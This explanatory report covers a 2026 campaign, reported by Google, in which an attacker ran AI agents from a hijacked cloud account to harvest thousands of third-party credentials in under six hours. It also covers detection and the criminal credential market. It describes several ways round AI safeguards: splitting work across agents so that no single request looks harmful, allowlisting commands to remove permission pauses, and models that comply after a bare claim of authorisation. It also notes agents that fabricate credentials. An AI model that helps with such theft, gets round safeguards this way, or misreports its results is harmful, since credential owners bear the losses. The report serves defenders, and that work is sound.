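# The AI agent system that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, reported by Google in September 2026

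## What did Google and Mandiant report?

On 8 September 2026, Google reported that a suspected criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud account and used AI agents there to steal thousands of credentials belonging to others. A credential is anything that proves the right to use a system, such as a password. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. The attacker planned the campaign, built the software for it and ran it in under six hours. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected, observed the campaign in the second quarter of 2026.

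The hacking techniques were old. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers thought the campaign mattered because agents could run those techniques so quickly and independently. In a statement printed in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), said criminals like these "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to." This theft took less than six hours, so a security team that needs a working day to act on an alarm would have been too late to stop it.

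### Google's threat reports

GTIG is the Google unit that tracks hackers, both criminals and groups working for governments. Organisations that discover a break-in hire Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, to find out how the intruder got in and what they took. Mandiant's investigators examine the victim's systems, so Google can see more of a case like this one than most companies that make AI models, which usually see little beyond how customers misuse their own models.

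GTIG publishes its findings on hackers and AI in the AI Threat Tracker, a series that follows an analysis from January 2025 and comes out every two to four months. The November 2025 issue, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), added reports of malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. In February 2026, Google (2026) added reports of frequent attempts by private companies to copy AI models, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The May issue included the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal with an AI-developed zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw that the maker does not know about). Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) says the criminal planned to use it on a mass scale. In September, GTIG added reports of attackers using agents for several stages of an attack, and the six-hour campaign is the plainest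 example. The issue of 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", covered the spread of such agent systems among attackers.

The September issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", takes 43 minutes to read by Google's estimate, and only a small part of it is about the six-hour campaign. The issue covers activity from the second quarter, although CyberInsider calls it the Q3 tracker, presumably because it came out that quarter.

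GTIG's general argument in that issue begins with scripts, which criminals have long used to automate their attacks. A script repeats fixed steps and fails when it meets something its author did not foresee. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes, GTIG wrote that groups are now upgrading these scripts into "highly autonomous systems capable of reasoning through complex tasks". GTIG qualified this elsewhere in the report, saying it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets.

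The report also covers separate activity, mainly thefts by TeamPCP (which Google tracks as UNC6780), a criminal group that hides credential-stealing code in open-source software packages. Google did not link TeamPCP to the six-hour campaign.

### Credentials, cloud accounts and agents

Many credentials are used only by software, unlike the passwords people type. An API key, for example, is a long string of characters that one program sends to another to identify the customer making the request. An access token serves a similar purpose, often for a limited time. Security specialists call these credentials secrets. Anyone who has one can often use the service without a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, so a thief who collects secrets in bulk may be able to use many of them immediately.

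A cloud account is an organisation's account with a company that rents out computers over the internet. A thief who controls the account can start machines, store files and send internet traffic at the organisation's expense, and the traffic comes from a reputable address.

The attack therefore had two kinds of victim. The attacker first took over the cloud account of one organisation, the host victim. The attacker then used that account to steal credentials from other people and organisations, the third-party victims, who need not have had any dealings with the host victim.

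An AI agent gets a goal and some tools, takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next step, and repeats this until it finishes or gets stuck, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) describes attackers moving from chatbots to agents. They used to ask a model for code and then use it themselves, but increasingly they give the model an objective and access to tools. The coding assistants that programmers use every day already work this way, writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again, so a criminal who wants an agent can start from an ordinary product.

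In a multi-agent framework, several agents divide a task and pass results to one another. In an office, for example, one agent might collect invoices while another checks the sums. A playbook is a text file that tells an agent how to carry out a kind of task. The playbooks in this case were in markdown, a simple format that marks headings and lists with ordinary keyboard characters. Because a playbook is mostly plain language, its author can write it with little programming, and can reuse it for later jobs.

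### The order of events

Google placed the case in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker almost certainly broke into the host victim's cloud infrastructure before deploying the AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) gives the events in that order. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* is inconsistent. Its opening line says the agents carried out the break-in, but it later says the attacker compromised the cloud infrastructure first, in order to deploy the agents from it.

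Google described "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", wording that doesn't specify when the six hours began. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* counts them from after the break-in. On that reading, the figure measures how quickly the attacker could turn a stolen cloud account into a large theft. It excludes the time taken to get the account and any time the attacker held it before starting, which could have been an hour or a month.

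After gaining access to the account, the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions into a system that scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials. Both ITPro and SiliconANGLE describe the playbooks as "preconfigured". If the attacker wrote them before the break-in or reused them from an earlier attack, the six hours don't include all of the work. The campaign's speed would then be a little less surprising, but the campaign would be no less dangerous, because the attacker could use the same files on other cloud accounts.

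Mandiant's investigators then traced the campaign to what SiliconANGLE calls a suspected financially motivated actor. Several other outlets dropped "suspected", but the word matters because it marks the motive as the investigators' assessment. "Actor" can mean one person or several. The Hacker News refers to a hacking group, but nothing in the coverage shows how many people took part.

Google published the case on 8 September, at least ten weeks after the campaign and at most a little over five months after it.

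A second intrusion in the same quarter also involved AI agents in a hijacked cloud account, but it was separate from the six-hour campaign. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) describes how an intruder in April used a leaked access token to enter a victim's cloud, set up agent frameworks there and request more powerful hardware. This intruder wanted computing power, and SiliconANGLE attributes the intrusion to "another attacker".

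On 30 October, Google published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), in which GTIG and Mandiant advise defenders on intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent-based tools. These tools are modelled on software for testing an organisation's defences. The 16 November issue of Threat Tracker opens with a link to the September report. Google presented neither publication as an update on the six-hour campaign.

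### What Google stated, and what is missing

The table sets the facts that Google gave beside the gaps that remain in the press accounts of its report.

| Point | What Google stated | What the press accounts do not give |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An actor with a suspected financial motive | Name, country, number of people |
| Host victim | An organisation whose cloud infrastructure the attacker compromised | Name, industry, cloud provider |
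| Way in | The attacker had access to the cloud infrastructure before deploying the agents | How the attacker got that access |
| Tools | An AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, with markdown playbooks | Which chatbot; the wording of the prompt and playbooks |
| Theft | Thousands of third-party credentials | Exact count, owners, later use |
| Duration | Under six hours to plan, build and run the campaign | When the attacker first got into the account |
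| Date | Second quarter of 2026 | Day or month |

Some of these gaps are more certain than others. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), which appeared five weeks after the report, states that Google did not identify the actor or the host organisation, give an exact count or detail what became of the credentials. The only evidence that Google also omitted the chatbot's name, the way in and the date is that reporters left them out. ITPro, SiliconANGLE, Infosecurity Magazine and CyberInsider all summarise the case without any of the three. At least one of them would probably have named the chatbot if Google had, since the name was more newsworthy than most of what they reported. The way in is less newsworthy, so its absence from their coverage is weaker evidence that Google left it out.

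Some of these omissions are routine. Mandiant works for organisations that have been attacked, and firms in that business seldom name their clients. Google gives many of the groups it follows a number, such as UNC6780 for TeamPCP, even when it does not know who they are. The press accounts give no such number for this attacker, so outsiders have no way to link the campaign to others by the same attacker.

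The news reports all rely on GTIG's text and Hultquist's statement, and none cites a second investigator who examined the evidence, so they aren't separate confirmations. Google also sells protection against attacks of this kind. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short Google post that accompanied the November issue, advertises the company's AI Threat Defense product in the same sentence as the shift to autonomous attacks. None of this is a reason to doubt that the campaign took place. Mandiant investigates real break-ins for a living and would lose far more than it could gain by fabricating one. But Google chose which details to release and how to describe them, and its description relies heavily on words like "autonomous".

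The report doesn't name the chatbot, which is probably the most important gap for anyone judging that description. Google says the report covers misuse of its own Gemini models as well as other companies' tools, so the chatbot could have been Google's or a competitor's. If it was Gemini, Google may have had records of what the attacker typed and what the model did in reply. If it was a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run privately), Mandiant would have had to reconstruct the campaign largely from the files and logs in the host victim's account.

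## How did the agents plan, build and run the campaign?

Google briefly described what the operation used and what it achieved, but said very little about what happened in between. Investigators elsewhere have found working files from similar thefts, which show how a system of this kind usually fits together. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat research group, collected logs and instruction files that criminals left behind after using AI coding tools. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes the contents of a server that a credential thief had left open to the internet. Both sources cover other criminals, and the attacker Mandiant traced in the six-hour campaign may have worked differently.

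### The account and the playbooks

The attacker began with control of the host victim's cloud account and deployed the agents there. Google stated both facts.

The language model's location can only be inferred. If it was a commercial coding chatbot, it ran on its maker's servers, and the stolen account would have held only the surrounding program, which sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in its replies. An open-weight model could have run inside the account. Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of setting up such models in other hijacked cloud environments. The Hacker News notes that AI companies cannot monitor how models are used there.

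The attacker then gave the chatbot the playbooks and a prompt that ITPro describes as "simple". A simple prompt couldn't include what to look for, where to look and what to do when something goes wrong, so that knowledge must have come from the playbooks or from the model's general training. Google hasn't published the playbooks, and it is unknown how much came from each.

Programmers use files like these for legitimate work. *The Outer Loop*, a post on a Google developer forum, recommends writing a project's accumulated knowledge into "skill" files, so that an agent has to guess less when a prompt is vague. A bookkeeper's file might explain where the invoices are, how to treat a missing date and what the finished table should look like. The prompt "do this month's invoices" is then enough, both for the bookkeeper next month and for a colleague who has never done the invoices.

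One of the criminals in the Talos collection, a French speaker who stole credentials in bulk, had written a file of this sort. It required the assistant to start at least three research agents in parallel before writing code for any new online service. It also required one output file for credentials that worked, another for those that didn't, and a log. A separate settings file listed 121 kinds of command that the assistant could run without asking. Coding assistants commonly stop for permission before running a command, so a list like this removes many of the pauses that would require a person at the keyboard.

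Techzine's *Google* lists AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md among the playbooks used in the six-hour campaign. CyberInsider, in a more detailed account, reports that files with those names were on a separate server that Google found, so Techzine has probably confused the two cases. The names would reveal little either way, since many ordinary coding projects contain an AGENTS.md file.

Criminals can also pass playbooks to one another. Talos found that what criminals got out of AI depended largely on their existing skill, and that novices ended up with crude tools they couldn't improve. An expert's playbook gives a novice a better start. It is unclear from the coverage whether this attacker wrote the playbooks or got them from someone else.

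### Planning and building

The planning step took the prompt and playbooks as input and presumably produced an ordered list of tasks and a choice of targets. If the playbooks already set out the stages, the model only had to fill in the details, so it did little planning of its own.

The attacker also needed a list of internet addresses to scan. The coverage doesn't mention where it came from, but such lists are easy to get, so choosing targets may not have taken long. The French speaker's notes mention a source list of 90 million web addresses, and the thief in the DFIR case downloaded target lists from someone else's site.

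The agents turned the plan into a scanning pipeline, a chain of programs in which each works on the previous one's output. Google said the agents managed the pipeline, but it is unclear whether they wrote it from scratch or connected existing tools. A mixture is likely, because CyberInsider describes the wider trend as agents coordinating established tools.

Agents build software in the same loop they use for any other task. The model writes code, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The first version doesn't have to work, because the model can use the error messages to fix it.

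The pipeline exists because a model may take several seconds over each step, and every step costs money, while an ordinary program can check many addresses in the same time. It therefore makes sense for agents to write and supervise the scanner and leave the individual targets to it. The French speaker's system divided the work similarly. A fast program sifted the long list, and slower scripts dealt with the systems that looked promising.

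### Scanning and harvesting

The scanner took a list of addresses and returned a shorter list of systems that seemed to have a weakness. The harvesting programs then worked through that list and collected credentials. Google said both steps ran automatically from the playbooks. The press accounts don't give the number of systems the agents scanned or got into.

In similar operations, the list of victims was much shorter than the list of targets. The French speaker's input file held 9,180 machines, and the stolen files that Talos recovered came from 54. The thief in the DFIR case scanned millions of targets and had a little over 900 confirmed break-ins. Once inside a server, harvesting programs of this kind typically search its configuration files, where developers often leave passwords and keys.

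John Hultquist of GTIG called the six-hour operation a "mass exploitation campaign". Exploitation usually means taking advantage of a software flaw, and Google also described vulnerability scanning, so the attacker probably reached the credentials through weaknesses in the third parties' systems rather than by tricking people into entering passwords on fake pages. The coverage names no flaw or affected product. Some of the weaknesses may have been server setup mistakes, such as leaving a private file where anyone could download it. The French speaker's tools collected credentials from files like that as well as through a software flaw.

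The attacker is unlikely to have used a zero-day. GTIG said it had not seen attackers use a system that finds and exploits zero-days from start to finish against real targets. This attacker could still have already had one before the campaign, but Google would have had good reason to mention it.

React2Shell is the obvious candidate among known flaws. It is a hole in a popular toolkit for building websites that lets an outsider run code on the server. The French speaker and the thief in the DFIR case both used it, and the DFIR thief's archive contains files uploaded between 10 and 21 April 2026, in the same quarter as the six-hour campaign. This is weak evidence because it shows only that credential thieves were using the flaw that spring, and none of the coverage connects it to Google's case.

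### Repairing errors during the run

The agents also did what Google called real-time troubleshooting, without an operator stepping in. They changed code or settings in response to error messages and unexpected replies. This description is partly inference, because the coverage doesn't say what the errors were, how many there were or what share the agents fixed.

A program that contacts thousands of unfamiliar systems will get replies its author didn't expect. For example, suppose a weather service asks an agent to find yesterday's average rainfall across 200 stations. The agent writes and runs a program that expects each station to reply with a plain number, such as 4.2. The 57th station replies "4,2 mm". The program can't turn that into a number, so it stops and prints an error message that includes the reply.

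An ordinary script would stay stopped until somebody noticed, perhaps the next morning. The agent instead reads the error message as it would any other result. The model identifies a decimal comma and a unit of measurement, and rewrites the program to drop the unit and change the comma to a point. The agent tests the new version on station 57, gets 4.2 and continues with station 58. The interruption lasts about a minute.

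Now suppose that station 140 returns "0.17 in" because it measures in inches. The repaired program drops the unit and records 0.17, when the correct figure is about 4.3 millimetres. No error message prompts the agent to fix this, so the average comes out too low. The loop is good at repairing faults that produce error messages, but it can miss faults that don't, and a hasty repair can introduce them.

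Talos recorded the same behaviour in real intrusions. In one case, an AI assistant wrote and ran a testing tool, then changed its requests when a website's firewall blocked them. The person using it had specified little more than the desired outcome. In the DFIR case, the operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to find out why the scanner was missing targets and to review its test results. That operator asked for the repairs, whereas Google says the agents in the six-hour campaign made them unprompted.

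### Dividing the work

Google described the system as a multi-agent framework, but the coverage doesn't give the number of agents or their roles. Using several agents can save time, since one can repair the scanner while another sorts the scanner's results. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long job can exceed that limit, so splitting up the job helps by giving each agent less to read. *The Outer Loop* also recommends separate "maker" and "checker" agents, since a second agent may catch an error that the first would have built on.

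Splitting up the work can also help criminals get past AI companies' safeguards, which tend to judge each request separately, because a small piece of an attack can look innocent. Talos describes Hephaestus, an attack toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks, in which no single agent was given the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

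The main difficulty is coordination. Without a shared record, two agents may scan the same addresses, or one may work from a list that another has already replaced. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a 2025 case, describes software that handled coordination by tracking the state of the attack, moving it from one phase to the next and gathering the results of many sessions. Errors can also spread, because one agent may treat another's false result as fact.

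Getting such a team to work takes some effort. A Turkish-speaking criminal in the Talos files asked an AI assistant about running four agents in parallel, one each for problem-solving, research, development and writing. Talos found no evidence that the team ever operated.

### How such systems fail

Agents sometimes report that they succeeded when they didn't. Anthropic said that in the espionage case, Claude occasionally made up credentials or presented public information as a secret it had extracted, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A thief can reduce the problem by testing each credential automatically, as the French speaker's pipeline did, although the test itself can fail.

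Agents can also work for a long time without making progress. In a bulk email operation that Talos examined, much of the assistant's work was repairing faults that its earlier changes had caused. The signature that lets a mail provider verify a sender failed every day of the recorded period, and Gmail began to restrict the messages. In another case, an assistant ran a password-guessing program through about 1.9 million candidates without a successful login. Either problem could have used up the whole six hours.

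On a long job, the record of the task can outgrow what the model can read, and the agent may then repeat work or drop an instruction it received at the start. The usual remedy is to keep the important facts in files outside the model. A crash can also leave the record incomplete. In Google Cloud's example, an agent pays a supplier but crashes before it records the payment, and an agent that restarts from those books might pay twice. Google Cloud recommends saved checkpoints and a way to undo half-finished work.

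Some models in the Talos files refused to continue without proof of authorisation, but more often a bare claim of permission was enough. One criminal whose request was refused switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. Another model objected to a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after building a working version. The coverage of the six-hour campaign doesn't mention whether the chatbot refused anything.

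All these failures matter unusually little in bulk credential theft. A scanner that misses most of its targets still collects something from the rest. An invented password results in one failed login, and after a crash the program can scan the same addresses again. An intruder who wants one particular company has much less room for error, because a single mistake may raise the alarm. This may be partly why credential harvesting is among the first crimes in which agents have worked at this scale.

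### Old techniques, faster assembly

GTIG's view was that the agents' speed and independence were new but their techniques were not. Anthropic's data on the misuse of its own models fits this view. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with the standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and all of them fitted existing categories. But the catalogue had no entries yet for the behaviours that determine how fast and how widely the most dangerous attackers operate.

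Automated harvesting was not new either. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* documents an earlier campaign that collected credentials from web servers and displayed them in a searchable interface. The software needed no manual work once it had a target, and it compromised at least 766 servers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Red Hot Cyber reports that a much larger campaign in December 2025 compromised 59,128 servers in less than two days, or more than 1,200 an hour. At that rate, it would compromise over 7,000 servers in six hours. Server and credential counts aren't directly comparable, but thousands of credentials in six hours is clearly not a record for a harvesting program that already works.

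The six-hour figure is impressive because it covers everything from the attacker's prompt to the completed credential theft, including planning and building. In the DFIR case, the operator's online storage dates back to September 2025, seven months before the investigators examined the server, and the operator was still refining the scanner with Claude Code. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much faster the agents were, because the seven months include time spent running the scanner as well as building it, and the playbooks may be older than the campaign.

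## What was stolen, and from whom?

The attacker stole thousands of credentials belonging to people and organisations other than the host victim. The press accounts don't specify how many were passwords, API keys or access tokens.

### The host victim and the third-party victims

CyberInsider and The Hacker News both call the stolen credentials "third-party credentials". Shorter accounts, such as SiliconANGLE's, don't mention whose they were, which can give the impression that they came from the host victim's own cloud. SiliconANGLE reports only that thousands were stolen.

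Even that phrase is slightly ambiguous. Most companies hold keys to services they buy from others, such as payment processing, and security specialists call those third-party keys too. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), about a later Google report, uses "third-party API keys" for keys that intruders copied from their victims' own cloud accounts. If Google meant the same thing in September, all the stolen credentials could have come from the host victim.

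The other evidence makes it unlikely that the credentials came from the host victim's own account. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities and kept changing their internet address, and their outgoing traffic looked legitimate because it came from the host victim's addresses. An attacker who already controls an account needs none of this to read the files inside it, so the agents must have been contacting other people's systems.

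The host victim still suffered a serious break-in, and its addresses would have appeared in other organisations' logs as the source of the attack. The coverage doesn't mention whether the attacker also took the host victim's own credentials, but the attacker would have had little reason to leave them. In the other cloud break-ins that The Hacker News describes, the intruders soon searched code, databases and access logs for more credentials.

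Some of the third-party victims may still not know that they lost anything. Neither CyberInsider nor SiliconANGLE mentions whether anyone warned them.

### What "thousands" means

"Thousands" probably means between 2,000 and 10,000 credentials, since most writers would say "tens of thousands" for a total much above that. Stealing 2,000 in six hours would average about 333 an hour. The theft must have run faster than that, because the six hours also covered planning and building. If it took only the last two hours, 2,000 credentials would mean 1,000 an hour.

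The number of victims could be much smaller than the number of credentials. One server's configuration file might hold a database password, a cloud key and a key for sending email. If each server yielded 20 credentials, 2,000 credentials would come from only 100 servers, and one company might own several of those servers.

Elsewhere the ratio of credentials to victims is closer to one. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public code repositories, or about 1.3 per repository. One programmer may own many repositories, so there may be fewer victims than repositories. A count of credentials can also understate the number of victims, because a single database password may open the records of every customer of an online shop.

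It is also unclear how many of the credentials worked. Google says the attacker "compromised" them, which means only that the attacker obtained them. A collection like this usually includes expired tokens, keys the owner has already replaced and several copies of the same password.

The financial loss is even harder to estimate, because a thief with a key to a company's AI service can run up a six-figure bill in a day, but a key to an abandoned test project may be worthless.

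### Credentials within reach of a scanner

A mass scanner can collect only what it can reach without a login or by exploiting a flaw, which mostly excludes passwords that people memorise. Credentials used by software are more exposed. A program often has to log in to other services with nobody there to type a password, so developers tend to store its credentials in a file it can read.

On a web server, that file may sit in the same folder as the public pages. The server should refuse requests for it, but if one setting is wrong, it may send the file to anyone who requests it. These files usually have standard names, so a scanner can request the same few from every website on a long list. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes automated scanners that do this while posing as the programs AI companies use to read the web. *Hackers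 Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that one such scanner posed as 32 AI bots and looked for cloud configuration files, private keys (files that a computer uses to prove its identity) and other credentials.

Code repositories are the other large source. A repository holds a project's code and a record of every change. If a programmer types a key into the code during a test and later makes the project public, the key becomes public too. Deleting it afterwards doesn't help much, because the old version stays in the record. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on the hosting site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to The Hacker News' *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It* (2026). That averages nearly 20,000 every six hours, which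 is probably more than this attacker collected in total.

AI coding assistants have created a new way for credentials to leak. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, including any password in it, to a file. Some users publish that file with the rest of their project. Apiiro's 2,539 credentials came from files like this.

It is unclear which of these sources the six-hour campaign took credentials from. Its vulnerability scanning suggests servers more than repositories, but a scanning system can easily search both.

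Stolen credentials are worth little until somebody tests them, because the thief often can't tell by looking at one whether it still works or what it opens. In an invented example, a thief collects 2,000 credentials, of which 400 are duplicates and 1,000 have expired. Of the 600 that work, perhaps 30 open something a buyer would pay for. The thief has to find those 30 before their owners replace them, and every test leaves a record with the service the credential belongs to.

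The credential thief whose server The DFIR Report examined broke into systems more or less at random, but then sorted the access, checked the stolen data and was selective about what to pursue. The coverage of the six-hour campaign doesn't mention whether its agents tested what they collected.

### The Recon server

In a separate discovery, Google found a system built for this kind of sorting and testing. CyberInsider reports that GTIG came across an exposed command-and-control server, a computer an attacker uses to direct an operation. The server was running an agent-based platform called "Recon", short for reconnaissance, the stage when an attacker looks for targets and weaknesses.

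The server's folders contained three instruction or reference files for agents, named AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md. Coding assistants commonly read a file called AGENTS.md for instructions when they start work. The other two names suggest a store of facts and a guide to finding vulnerabilities, though CyberInsider doesn't describe the contents of any of the files. The server also had a folder for OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent program, and one called "memory", presumably for notes the agents kept between sessions.

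The system later appeared as a working dashboard where its operator could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. This number has the same limits as Google's "thousands", because CyberInsider doesn't report how many of the secrets passed the test, how many owners they had or how long the operator took to collect them.

None of the coverage reports a link between Recon and the six-hour campaign. Both used agents and markdown files to collect credentials, but those methods are too common to point to one author. The use of OpenClaw doesn't identify anyone either, because the credential thief described by The DFIR Report also used it. The 23,800 secrets therefore shouldn't be added to the six-hour campaign's total or treated as its exact count.

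### How thieves make money from credentials

The simplest way to profit from the credentials is to sell them, which brings in money quickly and leaves the riskier work to the buyer. TeamPCP, the group that hides credential-stealing code in open-source packages, either sells what it steals or works with extortion gangs, according to The Hacker News. Some of these gangs use ransomware to lock a victim's files until the victim pays, while others copy the files and threaten to publish them.

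Extortion can bring in much more from a single victim, but only if the credential leads to something valuable. In one case in Google's September report, thieves stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company. SiliconANGLE reports that they threatened to publish both unless the company paid. Mandiant handled several such cases that quarter, at technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe.

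A thief can also use the victim's computers, as the intruder with the leaked access token did in April. Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to generate cryptocurrency, a practice called cryptojacking.

LLMjacking is the newer version, in which criminals run large language models (LLMs) on somebody else's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, covers this practice. The thief needs either an API key for a model or access to a cloud account that can run one. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which intruders switched on AI services that the organisation had never used, so even organisations that aren't AI customers can be victims.

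Some thieves use the models themselves, and others resell access through services that Google calls "LLM Mixers". A mixer gathers many stolen keys and uses them to send its customers' requests to the models. The customers pay the criminals, and the AI provider bills the owners of the keys. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google sees a growing division of labour between criminals who break in and those who run the resale business. A thief with no interest in AI might therefore still find a buyer for AI keys.

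Google found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before they cut off access. In one case, criminals made more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours. One resale service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while its customers ran up almost $1 million in charges to a single victim.

The criminals probably earned far less than that victim lost. A reseller charging $60 a month would need more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in $1 million. Google's figures also come largely from incidents that Mandiant investigated, and a company is more likely to call in investigators over a huge bill than a small one. The figures show how much damage a stolen key can do, but a thief would earn much less from a typical one.

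Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, Muncaster reports. Hultquist saw a danger beyond the companies that pay the bills, and said in a statement quoted by Sugue that securing AI accounts would also protect the wider community "from a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Agents can be expensive to run, but a criminal with stolen AI keys can run them at somebody else's expense and use them to steal more keys.

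Any of these businesses could have used the stolen credentials. Mandiant suspects a financial motive, which fits all of them, but the coverage doesn't mention a sale, an extortion demand or a fraudulent bill traced to the credentials. Neither Sugue nor Muncaster connects the LLMjacking cases to this attacker. What happened to the credentials is unknown, and any that their owners haven't replaced may still work.

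## How did the operation hide, and how was it detected?

Google said the campaign hid by repeatedly changing the internet address its agents sent traffic from, and by sending that traffic from the host victim's own addresses, which looked legitimate. Both methods made the scan harder for outsiders to recognise or block, but did little to hide it from the host victim or its cloud provider. The coverage doesn't show whether either noticed.

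### Changing addresses

An IP address is the number a website uses to send its reply to a visitor, so every visitor has to supply one, and many defences rely on it. Suppose a website cuts off any address that makes more than 100 requests in an hour. A scanner that sends 5,000 requests from a single address gets only the first 100 through. If it spreads them evenly over 100 addresses, each one sends 50, and the website cuts none of them off.

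Rotation also weakens blocklists, which are lists of addresses used in attacks. Somebody has to notice an attack, report the address and distribute the new list before a firewall can block the traffic, and by then the attacker may have moved to another address. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and newer alternatives to blocklists, describes attackers who use AI and proxies (relays that pass on traffic under their own addresses) to rotate too quickly for databases of addresses to help.

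Criminals were rotating IP addresses long before they had AI agents. The *Hide Infrastructure* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of hacking techniques, includes an operation called Quad7, in which attackers tried passwords through hijacked home and small-office connections and rotated among them to avoid blocks.

According to ITPro, the agents in the six-hour campaign ran "IP rotation logic without manual intervention". This may not have required an agent, because an ordinary script can change its IP address after every 50 requests. An agent adds something only if it decides when to change, for example after reading a reply that shows a website has blocked it. It is unclear from the coverage which happened.

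It is also unclear where the new addresses came from. A cloud customer can usually get a new address within minutes by starting another machine or asking the provider for one. That would fit both of Google's statements, since each new address would still belong to the host victim's account.

### The host victim's addresses

Many firewalls also use reputation scores, which rate an address by its past behaviour and the network it belongs to. A server that a criminal rents from a careless hosting company may have a poor score before the attack begins, while a server in a real business's cloud account usually has a good one. A defender also cannot block the whole cloud provider, because thousands of other customers, perhaps including the defender's own suppliers, send traffic from the same address ranges.

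This trick isn't new either. MITRE ATT&CK lists Operation Digital Eye, in which attackers used public cloud services to hide their activity, and the SolarWinds break-ins, in which the intruders connected through IP addresses in the victim's country.

The disguise has limits, and CyberInsider says only that it potentially made the traffic harder to tell from normal activity. People don't usually browse from a data centre, so an online shop can reasonably be suspicious of a shopper with a cloud address. The address also doesn't hide what a visitor requests, and a request for a website's private configuration file is suspicious wherever it comes from. Defenders could catch a scan like this one by checking what visitors request, but would probably miss it if they checked only addresses.

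### What the host victim and the cloud provider could see

The host victim was in a much better position to notice. Cloud providers log actions in each account, such as starting a machine, requesting an address or changing a user's permissions. A company's servers also tend to contact the same services every day, so a server that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar systems is easy to spot. But somebody has to check the logs and traffic, and many organisations watch incoming traffic more closely than outgoing traffic.

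The attacker may have run the agents on machines the host victim already had instead of starting new ones. That would have left fewer log entries, but the outgoing traffic would have been just as unusual.

The cloud bill probably gave little warning, because scanning needs little computing power. At a hypothetical 10 cents an hour each, ten small machines would cost $6 over six hours, which few companies would notice. The intruder who hijacked a different cloud account in April wanted the powerful chips that run AI models, which are expensive enough to stand out on a bill. The six-hour campaign would have needed such chips only if the attacker ran an open-weight model inside the account. Even then, billing figures often lag by hours, so the campaign could have ended before the charge appeared.

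The cloud provider could see how much traffic left the account and where it went. Organisations that notice a scan also often complain to the provider responsible for the address it came from. But some customers scan other systems for legitimate reasons, such as a security test the owner ordered, and a provider that cuts off a customer by mistake may do real damage to that customer's business.

If the attacker used a commercial chatbot, its maker could have noticed the campaign too. SiliconANGLE reports that Google caught a different group, an alleged China-linked espionage group, using Gemini to design an automated hacking framework, and disabled the assets tied to the effort while the group was still trying to build it. None of the accounts mentions a similar intervention in the six-hour campaign.

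### Who raised the alarm?

Very little is public about how the operation was detected, beyond Mandiant's involvement. The September report drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of hackers and the defences built into Google's own platforms. Mandiant's investigators handled this case, so presumably an organisation had called them in.

The press accounts don't identify that organisation or say who first noticed the campaign, when they noticed it, or whether the agents were still running at the time. EconoTimes reports that Mandiant "observed" the campaign, which could mean investigators watched the attack live or read the logs weeks later. If anyone did notice during the run, it was too late to prevent the theft of thousands of credentials.

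According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which summarises the company's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Somebody outside told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. Attackers mostly get in touch to demand a ransom, and in ransomware cases they were the first to notify the organisation 44% of the time. A thief who plans to sell or use credentials quietly has no such reason to make contact. These percentages don't show who detected the six-hour campaign.

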